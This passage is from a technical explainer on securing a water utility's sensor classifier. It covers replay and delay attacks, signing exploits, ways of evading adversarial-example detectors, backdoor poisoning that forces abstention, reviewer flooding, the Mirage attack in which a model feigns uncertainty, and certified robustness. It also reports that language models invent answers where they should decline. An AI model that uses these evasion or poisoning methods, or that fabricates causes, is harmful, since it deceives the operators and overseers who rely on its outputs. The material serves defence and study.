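| 10:06 | A copy of message 42 | Valid | Already seen | Rejects it |
| 10:09 | Message 44, intact | Valid | New | Accepts it and notes that 41 and 43 are missing |

Rejecting repeated messages doesn't require a check for gaps, so the company has to program that check itself. The server should wait briefly for late messages, then have the station resend any readings still missing. The server can detect a gap only when a later message arrives, so it also needs a timer that raises an alarm when a station has sent nothing for, say, ten minutes. After a power cut, a station must not reuse old message numbers. It can avoid this by skipping ahead, but that leaves a gap that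 no attacker caused.

An attacker can also hold messages back. If the attacker blocks everything from message 44 onwards and delivers 44 at 14:00, the message's code is valid and its number is new, but the reading is four hours old. IETF's *Attacks on CoAP* (2022) warns that attackers can delay requests even on links protected by OSCORE or TLS, the encryption behind "https". Such a delay could make a valve open long after the operator meant it to.

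The station can put the time in each message, but then the server has to trust the station's clock. Amsüss, Preuß Mattsson and Selander, in *RFC 9175*, describe a challenge that needs only the server's clock. The server issues a fresh value at time t₀, the station includes it in its next message, and the server accepts the message at time t₁ only if

t₁ − t₀ < T

where T is the longest delay the owner will tolerate. The server can send the next challenge with its reply to the last message, which saves a round trip. Since station 7 reports every three minutes, T has to be longer than that, perhaps five minutes. If a gateway decrypts the traffic, a challenge may show only that the gateway is responding, so the station has to answer it inside protection that reaches all the way to the server.

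### Signing at the point of capture

These checks protect a reading only after the station has computed its code, so computing the code closer to the sensor gives an attacker less opportunity to interfere beforehand. For this reason, some cameras sign each photograph as they take it.

In September 2025, the owner of a Nikon Z6 III got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He converted the picture to Nikon's own file format and passed it through the camera's multiple-exposure mode. The signature was valid because C2PA bases trust on whose key signed the file, and the camera had used its real key. Nikon suspended the service, but cameras that already had certificates could keep signing as long as their owners didn't synchronise them. Nikon also revoked every certificate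 it had issued, so genuine photographs lost their proof of origin too, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports.

The water company should look for a probe whose signing chip takes measurements straight from the sensor. Before buying, an engineer can check whether the chip will sign a made-up reading fed in through the memory card, the maintenance port or any special recording mode.

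### Props: proving where data came from without showing all of it

Suppose a neighbouring utility keeps useful readings on a password-protected website. One of its employees could download them for the water company, but couldn't prove that they were unaltered, because web servers don't normally sign the data they send. Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, proposed protected pipelines, or "props", which supply this proof without any change to the website. For the two utilities, a prop would work like this:

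1. The employee logs in through a special app, which fetches the readings.
2. A filter removes what the neighbour wants to keep private, such as the names of its sites.
3. The app produces a proof that the remaining data came from that website and that only this filter changed it.
4. The water company checks the proof and decides whether the filter is acceptable.

A filter that deleted every contaminated day would also produce a valid proof, so the company should accept only filters it has approved in advance, as Juels and Koushanfar suggest.

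A prop can also cover the prediction. In one example from Juels and Koushanfar, a loan applicant runs a lender's model on bank statements and proves that the model made its decision using authentic statements, without revealing them. The proofs can come from attested hardware or cryptographic methods known as zkTLS. Juels and Koushanfar considered props practical with existing tools but reported no experiments.

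A team that includes both of them has since built a prototype, described in *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026). It fetches a person's financial, health or email records, or a company's code, and issues a signed statement such as "stable employment income". The data fetching and a language model run on attested Intel and NVIDIA hardware. The team reports that several zkTLS systems are in production, but that nobody has yet deployed credentials like theirs at scale.

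### Genuine sources with false content

Juels and Koushanfar argue that props limit adversarial inputs because an attacker can't submit arbitrary data. Breckenridge and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. In their test, a language model used 20 purchases to rate each shopper's knowledge of electronics from 0 to 10. The simulated attacker could add real purchases to the history but couldn't alter old ones. The researchers treated the nearest of three ratings by larger models as the correct score.

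| Attacker's budget | Average error in the score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.45 points |
| $20 | 1.24 points |
| $100 | 1.75 points |

An attacker who could insert any text could move the score as far as they liked for free. Authentication made the attack cost money, but not much. Breckenridge and colleagues used a fairly simple search for the best purchases and expect that stronger attacks could do more damage.

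Faking what a physical sensor measures may cost an attacker even less. A working camera will sign a photograph it takes of a screen, and an attacker can deceive station 7 with just a bucket of clean water. The company has to look for signs of such attacks in the measurements themselves.

### Neighbours and physical limits

If water takes 40 minutes to flow from station 6 to station 7, a rise in conductivity at station 6 should reach station 7 about 40 minutes later. If it never arrives, one of the two readings may be false, or the water may have mixed with a cleaner stream. The server should compare readings taken about 40 minutes apart, because comparing simultaneous readings would flag every genuine change.

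Checking readings against physical limits catches other errors. A chlorine level can't be negative, and the temperature of a large river won't jump by eight degrees in three minutes. If an attacker puts a river intake's sensors in a bucket of tap water, the chlorine reading may reveal it, because tap water often contains chlorine and river water has almost none. The attacker could use yesterday's river water instead, but its temperature would drift towards air temperature while the river's did not.

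These rules take few resources to run and are easy to explain, but an attacker who knows the limits can stay within them. Real contamination can also push readings outside the limits, so the company should investigate those readings instead of discarding them.

### Detectors that attackers learned to fool

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers have built many detectors for such inputs, mostly images. Some use a second neural network, and others look for statistical oddities in the input or in the classifier's internal values. These detectors are meant to work better than a check for low model confidence, because an attacker can easily raise the model's confidence.

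Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and got past all of them. Against attackers who knew the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows three of the detectors on handwritten digits. Without a detector, the attack had to change an image by an average distance of 2.05.

| Detector | Caught when the attacker didn't know about it | Attack success when the attacker did | Average change needed |
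|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier has an extra category for attacks | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| A separate network looks for attacks | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| The classifier runs 30 times with random parts switched off, and disagreement raises an alarm | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

To defeat the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into one model with an extra category for attacks. For the water company, the categories would be "clean", "contaminated" and "attack". The attacker then searches for a small change to the input that makes the combined model output "clean", which fools both the classifier and the detector.

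The first attack on the random detector failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. The second attack used changes chosen to fool many randomised versions of the classifier at once, and 98% succeeded. With only the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly robust. It was still the best of the ten, and on small colour photographs it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them.

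### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier detecting a manipulated input can be than classifying it correctly. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes up to some size could, with unlimited computing time, build a classifier that withstands changes half as large.

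Suppose the company's detector accepts the genuine chlorine reading, 0.50, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered reading within 0.2 of it. An attacker changes the reading to 0.60, and the detector rejects it. The new classifier then searches every value within 0.1 of 0.60, from 0.50 to 0.70, for one that the detector accepts. It will find one, because the range includes the genuine 0.50. Any value it finds is at most 0.2 from 0.50 and has been accepted, so its label must be correct.

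This search is easy with one measurement but infeasible with thousands of pixels. Tramèr uses the proof to check whether published claims are plausible. One detector's results implied a classifier that was right 75% of the time under attack, while the best known classifier was right 30% of the time under attacks of the same size. The results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. These results could still be correct if extra computing time greatly improves robustness, but Tramèr thinks it more likely that the tests used weak attacks. Researchers later broke several of these detectors.

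The proof applies to changes with a measurable size. It says nothing about a bucket of clean water, which replaces the whole reading.

### Recent evaluations

Researchers now more often test detectors against attackers who know about them. In the test for *USAD* (2026), the attacker has full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks aimed at both. In one test of *GeoDetect* (2026), the attacker knows the method but not the clean examples the detector uses for comparison. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting how often the attacks succeed, so that readers can see whether a good result comes from a strong detector or a weak attack. These tests are better than most from 2017, but a detector's designers usually run them, and a poorly designed attack can still make the detector look good.

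Testing a detector on unfamiliar attacks is useful, but less demanding than testing it on attacks designed to fool it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one kind of attack performed well on four others. None of those four was designed to fool the detector, though the paper also includes a separate test with attacks that were.

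Another kind of detector looks for series of similar queries, because an attacker without a copy of the model may need thousands of attempts to find a working change. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that two standard attacks never succeeded against its detector. The same attacks had beaten an older detector on large photographs 35% and 55% of the time, after an average of about 23,000 and 41,000 queries. An adaptive attack got past the new detector but added a lot of visible noise, which the paper says defeats the purpose. That may be true for photographs, but nobody looks at the water company's readings one by one, so noise wouldn't necessarily expose an attacker.

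### 105 alarms for five attacks

A detector that catches every attack can still be impractical if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose an attacker alters five of a day's 10,000 readings. The detector catches all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995, or about 100 readings. Fewer than 5% of the roughly 105 alarms are real, and if each takes ten minutes to investigate, staff would spend about 17.5 hours on them that day.

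| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | All alarms per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 105 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 15 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 6 | 83% |

On days without an attack, every alarm is false, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms. This detector is right about 99% of the time, so its overall accuracy does not show the problem. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate. The water company should ask for the share caught at a rate of 0.1% or lower, and measure false alarms on its own readings over a full year, including storms and repairs.

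It could also raise an alarm only when two checks flag the same reading, such as the detector and the comparison with neighbouring stations. If each wrongly flags 1% of readings and their errors are independent, both will flag the same genuine reading only about once a day. But a storm could easily trigger both, and an attacker could avoid an alarm by fooling just one.

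## Declining to predict when the evidence is weak

A reading can pass every check and still leave the classifier with scores of 0.55 for "clean" and 0.45 for "contaminated". The classifier can then decline to predict and pass the reading to a technician. The company has to decide how weak the evidence must be before the classifier declines and what happens to declined readings, and an attacker can exploit both decisions.

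### When a referral costs less than a guess

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs 0.1. If the more likely label has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the answer is wrong that often. A referral always costs 0.1, so the model should decline when

1 − p > 0.1, which means p < 0.9

Chow's rule is to answer only when the expected loss from answering is lower than the loss from a referral. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.1. If the answer has probability p = 0.95 of being correct, the expected loss from answering is 0.05, so answering is better. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3, so referral is better. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require the exact value of p. If a referral has a loss of 0.2, the model only has to determine whether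 p is above 0.8.

Missing contamination is worse than a false alarm, so the company might set the penalty for a miss at 5 and for a false alarm at 1. If q is the probability of contamination, the expected penalty is 5q for answering "clean" and 1 − q for answering "contaminated". If referring a case carries a penalty of 0.1, the model should answer "clean" only when q is below 2%, answer "contaminated" only when q is above 90%, and refer everything in between.

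### Calibrated scores

The rule works only with true probabilities, and classifier scores often aren't true probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that true probabilities are impossible to know exactly in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that they are especially difficult to estimate with deep neural networks.

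A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the readings with a top score of 0.9 are right. The company can test this by grouping checked readings by score. Suppose 400 of a day's 10,000 predictions are wrong, as follows.

| Group | Readings | Average top score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most certain | 9,000 | 0.99 | 99.2% | 0.2 points |
| Less certain | 500 | 0.93 | 84% | 9 points |
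| Least certain | 500 | 0.80 | 50% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of readings in each group. Here it is only about 2.1 percentage points, yet Chow's rule makes the wrong decision for the middle group. It accepts the group because its confidence of 0.93 is above the 0.9 threshold. The group's 80 errors add 80 to the total loss, while referring all 500 readings would have added 50.

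A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The company would choose the constant that best fits its checked readings. With two labels, this changes the scores but keeps the readings in the same order of confidence. If the model is more confident about a wrong answer than a right one, it still will be afterwards. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on abstention, argues that calibration alone can't fix errors in ranking.

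### Error against answer rate

If the ranking is good, the company can lower the error rate by declining the least certain readings first. The table continues the same example, with Chow's costs of 1 and 0.1 in the last column.

| Readings declined | Answer rate | Errors left | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 400 | 4.0% | 400 |
| 500 | 95% | 150 | 1.6% | 200 |
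| 1,000 | 90% | 70 | 0.8% | 170 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 50 | 0.6% | 250 |

Declining the 500 least certain readings removes 250 of the 400 errors and leaves 150 among 9,500 answers. If the model had declined 500 readings at random, it would have removed only about 20 errors, and the error rate would still be 4%. If the 400 errors had been the 400 least certain readings, declining those would have removed every error. The total cost is lowest when the model declines 1,000 readings, but the company's staff can review only 600 cases a day, so the company has the model decline 500.

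Rabanser traces the distance between a model's curve and the perfect one to five sources:

- noise in the data, which the company can reduce by having several people label each reading;
- a model that is too simple, for which the remedy is a larger one;
- poor ranking of the scores;
- chance variation in a small test set, which more checked readings reduce;
- other problems, such as failed training or conditions that have changed since.

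The company should also draw the curve for contaminated readings alone, because errors on such rare readings barely change the overall error rate.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The error rates in the table come from one sample, and the rates on future inputs could be higher by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a threshold so that the true error rate stays below a target with high probability. To use their method, the owner needs labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on.

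1. Choose a target error rate, such as 2%, and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee is false, such as 0.1%.
2. Sort the examples by the model's confidence and try the score in the middle as the threshold.
3. Count the examples above the threshold, a, and the errors among them, e.
4. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
5. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more examples. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

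The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(a, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵃ⁻ʲ = δ ÷ k, for j from 0 to e

where C(a, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from a. The left side is the chance of seeing e errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. The number of steps, k, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of examples, rounded up. Dividing δ by k allows for the fact that the search tries several thresholds and could get lucky with one of them.

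Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on small colour photographs, using about 5,000 to set the threshold and 5,000 to check it. The original classifier was wrong 6.5% of the time.

| Target error rate | Answer rate in the check | Error rate in the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The method needs a lot of checked data. Suppose the water company uses its 200 trusted readings with δ = 0.1%. Even if the model accepted all 200 and made no mistakes, the bound would be 4.4%. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 920 accepted readings with no mistakes. A separate 1% guarantee for contaminated readings would require about 920 accepted contaminated readings, also with no mistakes.

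The proof also assumes that future inputs are independent draws from the same source as the labelled examples, which an attacker can easily violate. Suppose the guarantee is a 1% error rate among the model's answers, and the attacker finds one false reading that the model labels "clean" with a score of 0.99. The attacker controls station 7, which sends 500 readings a day, and makes every one of them that false reading. The model accepts all 500, and the error rate among its answers rises to about 6%, even though the threshold, the model and the calculation have not changed.

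### Choosing a signal

The method works with any measure of confidence, but a poor one leaves few readings that the model can answer.

| Signal | How it works | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | Declines if the highest score is low | None | A wrong answer with a high score |
| Ensemble disagreement | Declines if separately trained models disagree | Training and running every model | A mistake that all the models share |
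| Dropout disagreement | Runs one model repeatedly with random parts switched off | Many runs per reading | Much the same as the top score |
| Checkpoint disagreement | Compares copies of the model saved during training | Storing and running the copies | A mistake the model made throughout training |
| Distance from training data | Declines if no training reading is similar | Storing and searching the training data, or a summary of it | A false reading with ordinary values |

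The simplest signal, the top score, can work better than dropout disagreement. In tests by Geifman and El-Yaniv, the two did almost equally well on two sets of small photographs, but the top score was clearly better on ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. When the model answered for 60% of the ImageNet images, about 10% of its answers were wrong with the top score and more than 20% with dropout.

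Ensembles are among the most effective signals but need a lot of computation, so Rabanser used checkpoints instead, which are copies of a model saved during training. If the label for a reading keeps changing late in training, the final model is more likely to be wrong about it. He reports that this signal matched or beat the best existing methods without the extra computation of an ensemble. It also still worked well when training included random noise to protect private data, although the noise made many other signals worse. Rabanser was testing his own method, so the company should compare it with the top score on its own readings.

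If the company already trains one model per station, it can use their votes as a signal without training any more models. An attacker with a gateway can control four stations, so the company could refer any prediction that four changed votes would overturn. Distance from the training data can flag unfamiliar readings that still get a high score. A reading with ten times the usual conductivity may lie so far from the boundary between "clean" and "contaminated" that the top score is 0.99, even though the training data contained nothing like it. Some methods, such as randomised smoothing, include a rule for declining, and others return a set of possible labels instead of a single answer.

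None of these signals stops an adaptive attacker by itself, as Carlini and Wagner showed for dropout disagreement.

### Language models that answer anyway

The language model that drafts the company's incident reports also sometimes needs to decline to give a cause. If an attacker deletes the readings from the hour of a spill, the model should report that they are missing instead of inventing a cause.

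*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training is meant to improve. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but two later papers still describe the problem as unsolved. *Twin Worlds* (2026) attributes it to training that rewards benchmark scores instead of recognising limits, and *PhantomBench* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to be helpful are less likely to decline.

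Models may have more trouble declining an unanswerable question than recognising one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, yet often fail to decline when it can't.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to answer "I don't know" when declining has the higher expected reward. Each prompt states the reward for declining, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above the reward for declining. This is Chow's rule again, with a reward for declining instead of a penalty. The trained model also declines answerable problems that are too hard for it, which AbstentionBench doesn't separate from other answerable questions.

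An "I don't know" alone isn't much help to a technician. *EARS* (2026), which studies systems of several cooperating models, argues that a model should also give its reason and enough information to choose the next step. For example, "No readings from station 7 between 14:00 and 15:00" shows the technician where to look. The company can test its model by deleting an hour of data or asking for a report on station 21, which doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* found that behaviour on invented concepts is a good predictor of behaviour on rare real ones.

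### Guarantees against inputs that an attacker chooses

An attacker's inputs can break the guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv, but other proofs allow for such inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker knows the model and the training data and can replace any number of inputs with anything. But it also assumes that the model has the whole batch of inputs before it selects which ones to answer.

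Suppose conductivity is below 400 in every clean training reading and above 700 in every contaminated one. The model puts the boundary at 550, but a boundary at 450 would fit the training data just as well. If 300 of today's 10,000 readings are at 500, the two rules disagree on 3% of the batch, so the algorithm declines to classify those readings. If only one reading is at 500, the algorithm accepts the model's classification, which may be wrong. The algorithm repeatedly searches for a rule that fits the training data but disagrees with the model on more than a tolerated share of the batch, and declines to classify the readings on which they disagree.

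This limits errors because the true rule also fits the training data. If the model's answers were wrong too often, the search would find the true rule and decline the readings where that rule and the model disagreed. The model also never declines a training reading, so it rarely declines unaltered readings from the same source.

With n training readings and n new ones, the share of wrong answers and the share of genuine readings declined are each at most

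√((2d ÷ n) × log₂ 2n) + (1 ÷ n) × log₂(1 ÷ δ)

with probability 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension introduced earlier. For a linear classifier with nine measurements, d is 10. If n is 10,000 and δ is 1%, the limit is 17%, far above the 4% of errors that the company's model makes on an ordinary day. With a million readings of each kind, it is 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better, because the error has to shrink with the square root of n.

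There can't be a fixed limit on how many altered readings the model may decline, because it may have no way to answer them correctly. The proof also assumes that some rule in the model's family is always right. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, the limit can't fall below the order of 10%.

A drinking-water alarm can't wait for a day's batch of readings. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies readings that arrive one at a time, when an attacker can insert as many as they like. The model loses a point for each wrong answer and each genuine reading it declines, but not for declining an inserted reading. It receives the true label after each reading.

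The model keeps every rule that fits the labels so far. For each new reading, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each label. If a lot would remain either way, it declines to predict. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake rules out a large share of the remaining rules. This limits the number of mistakes, however many readings the attacker inserts.

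Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the bound. If the model knows how genuine readings are distributed, it makes at most

d × log(1 + β) ÷ log(4/3)

mistakes in T readings, and declines at most 2T ÷ β genuine ones on average. The owner can choose any positive β. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, setting β to 10,000 gives at most 320 mistakes and two genuine readings declined. Setting it to 100 gives at most 160 mistakes and 200 declined.

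Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. Without it, according to *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), the total number of errors must grow at least as fast as the square root of T, even for very simple models. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every family of models with a finite VC dimension, and Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off. The last column of the table omits constants.

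| Readings (d = 10) | Mistakes if the distribution is known | Mistakes, and genuine readings declined, if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At most 320 | About 320 of each |
| 1,000,000 | At most 480 | About 3,200 of each |

The figures for an unknown distribution hold only if the attacker chooses the inserted readings in advance. Blanchard and colleagues give a bound on mistakes for linear classifiers when the attacker adapts, but with nine measurements and 10,000 readings the bound is far more than 10,000 mistakes, so it guarantees nothing at this scale.

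The water company doesn't fit this theory well, because it learns the true label mainly for readings that the model declines, which staff then check. Blanchard and colleagues cover the cases in which the model learns every label or only the labels of readings it answers. The theory also assumes that every label is correct for the recorded reading, so it offers no protection against someone putting a probe in a bucket of tap water.

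The least realistic assumption is that declining an attacker's reading is free, since a technician still has to review it.

### Flooding the reviewers

On a normal day, the model refers 500 readings to staff, who can review 600. An attacker who makes 5% of the 9,500 accepted readings uncertain adds 475 referrals, bringing the total to 975, more than staff can review. Controlling one station is enough, because each station sends about 500 readings a day and the model normally accepts 475 of them. The attacker only has to send values near the boundary between "clean" and "contaminated".

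Staff fall behind by 375 cases a day, or 2,625 in a week. If they pick cases at random, a referral about real contamination has only a 62% chance of being reviewed on the first day. An attack can therefore succeed without fooling the classifier, because staff may not see the warning in time.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe the choice an owner faces with two formulas. If a is the share of inputs that the model declines,

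average quality = (1 − a) × quality of the model + a × quality of the fallback

average cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

A simple fallback, such as a fixed rule, can handle any number of cases but gives worse answers. A good fallback needs far more resources. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person, for example, takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify something. In one of their examples, an app store's staff review any app that the malware detector can't classify safely. An attacker who hides a trigger in a popular software library can send the staff so many apps that the store can no longer release updates.

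### Poison that makes a model decline

An attacker can also prepare a flood of declined predictions during training. Lorenz and colleagues studied systems that answer only if a program called a certifier can prove that small changes to the input wouldn't change the prediction. They added training images with a small white square in the corner and gave each one a random label. The model couldn't learn a consistent answer for images with the square, so it gave the possible labels similar scores and the proof usually failed.

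The attack needed only enough poisoned images to equal 1% of the clean training data. In one test on handwritten digits, it cut the share of images with the square that the certifier could approve from 92% to 16%. The share for ordinary images fell by only one percentage point, so a normal test wouldn't have revealed the attack. Existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect.

The attack didn't always make the model decline. When the researchers trained the model specifically to pass the certifier and allowed for the largest changes, the certifier still approved 94% of the images with the square. But a certifier proves only that a prediction is stable, and many of those predictions were wrong, since models trained this way averaged 9% accuracy on such images across all five sizes of change.

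For the water company, 1% is 100 readings, which one station could easily supply. The company might notice the random labels when it scores each station's training data. After deployment, the company could look for a group of referrals that share an odd value, such as a conductivity of exactly 413.7.

### An owner who lowers confidence on purpose

Abstention also lets a dishonest model owner drive people away without refusing them. A lender that doesn't want certain applicants could make its model falsely report uncertainty about them, then send them through a slow manual review until many give up, while its records show few refusals.

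*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), also a chapter of Rabanser's thesis, introduces such an attack, called Mirage. The owner trains the model normally and then trains it further with a different goal for the chosen group. For a loan with two possible outcomes, the goal might be a score of 0.6 for the correct outcome and 0.4 for the other. The prediction is still right, but its score is below a threshold of 0.9, so the model declines to predict.

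The researchers tried this on several groups, including loan applicants under 35 with poor credit who wanted to improve their homes. The table shows that it changed accuracy only slightly.

| Data | Accuracy for the group, before and after | Calibration error for everyone, before and after | Time to audit one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.9 points, 2.9 points | 0.42 seconds |
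| Income | 76.3%, 76.3% | 1.1 points, 2.3 points | 0.73 seconds |
| Faces | 61.7%, 61.8% | 6.7 points, 17.3 points | 333 seconds |

An audit of calibration can find the problem that an audit of accuracy would miss, because the model is right far more often than its low scores suggest. The proposed check, Confidential Guardian, groups an auditor's test records by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of correct predictions. A lender may not want to reveal its model, so it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the result correctly with the model it had committed to. At the speeds in the table, an audit with 1,000 records would take seven minutes for the loan model and almost four days for the face model.

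The check works only if the auditor's records include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A gap can also have an innocent cause, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

A network attacker could use the same trick. A doctored model from the hub could classify station 7's readings correctly but always with low confidence, which would overload the reviewers even though no reading was false. The company has the model, so it can check for this without the cryptography, by comparing confidence scores with results for each station.

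### Limits per station and safe defaults

The company can stop one station from filling the queue by reserving 25 reviews a day for each of its 20 stations and sharing the remaining 100. If station 7 refers 500 readings, staff review between 25 and 125 of them, and the other 19 stations still get their usual 475 reviews.

The company shouldn't ignore the rest of station 7's referrals, because real contamination could also produce hundreds of uncertain readings. It should treat them as one incident and send someone to inspect the probe and take a water sample. An attacker who controls the gateway can flood the queue from four stations at once, but the other 16 keep their places in it. Limits per source don't work if an attacker can freely create new sources.

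The company must also decide how to treat a reading that is awaiting review. If the system treats it as clean, an attacker can flood the queue with doubtful readings and then pollute the river. A few hundred doubtful readings could also cut off the town's water if the system responds by shutting every intake. A better default is to close only the intake at the affected station after, say, 30 minutes without a review, and to draw water from storage or another intake. The company should test how long it can supply the town this way, since an attacker may try to continue for longer.

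Staff should also check some readings that the model accepted, since mistakes it makes with high confidence never reach the queue. Checking fifty a day, chosen at random, would use half of the spare capacity. With a normal error rate of 1.6%, staff would find about one mistake a day. If station 7 were repeating a false reading that the model accepts with a score of 0.99, they would find three or four a day.

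## Guaranteeing prediction quality when inputs are noisy or missing

The water company's classifier may score a reading 0.97 for "clean" but switch to "contaminated" if the chlorine value shifts slightly or the conductivity value doesn't arrive. Referring low-scoring readings to staff won't catch this, because the score describes only the reading that arrived. Some methods can prove how far a reading may change before the prediction changes, or how often a set of possible answers will include the right one. Others make predictions depend less on any one measurement or server, usually without a proof.

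### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the input can't shift this vote by much, whatever model does the classifying. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. For one water reading, their procedure goes like this:

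1. Make 100 copies of the reading and add noise to every measurement, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The most common label among the copies becomes the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new copies with fresh noise and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
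4. If p is above ½, return the label with its certified radius. Otherwise, decline to predict.

The radius is

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. If about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "clean", p is 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64.

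Changing the reading moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the share labelled "clean" falls gradually. Cohen and colleagues showed that it falls fastest when the model's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the change. In that worst case, a share that starts at p becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ) after a change of size d, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a share that starts at 90% is still at least 75% after a change of 0.3 and cannot reach 50% until the change is about 0.64. They also proved that no method can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

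A company that doesn't need the radius can use fewer copies and decline to predict when the top label's lead is not statistically significant. In a test on ImageNet, this rule led to declined predictions for 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

### What a distance of 0.64 means for water

The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the measurements. Chlorine and conductivity have different units, so the company first has to divide each measurement by its standard deviation. If chlorine has a standard deviation of 0.1 milligrams per litre, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to 0.064 milligrams per litre in chlorine alone. If an attacker changes all nine measurements equally, the same radius covers only 0.21 standard deviations in each.

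The company's threat model includes chlorine values that are off by up to 0.1 milligrams, a distance of 1. To certify a prediction to that distance with σ = 0.5, p must be at least 97.7%. Doubling the noise to σ = 1 lowers the requirement to 84.1%, but it may also make clean and contaminated water harder to tell apart. The model should train on readings with the same noise added, or it will classify the noisy copies badly.

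The number of copies also limits the radius that the procedure can certify. With σ = 0.5, the maximum is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000, even if every copy gets the same label.

If the genuine reading lies within 0.64 of the one that arrived, the certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives both the same label, though that label may be wrong. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the guarantee as covering additive changes. An attacker can simply replay last week's reading or put the probe in a bucket, which may change the reading by far more than 0.64. Filling in a missing value can also exceed that limit. If conductivity is three standard deviations above its mean and the system fills the gap with the mean, the reading moves by 3.

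An attacker can also make the smoothed classifier decline. Cohen and colleagues warn that a change slightly smaller than the radius can bring the vote close to even, leaving no clear lead. The certificate therefore doesn't protect the company's reviewers from a large number of referrals.

### Accuracy and computing time

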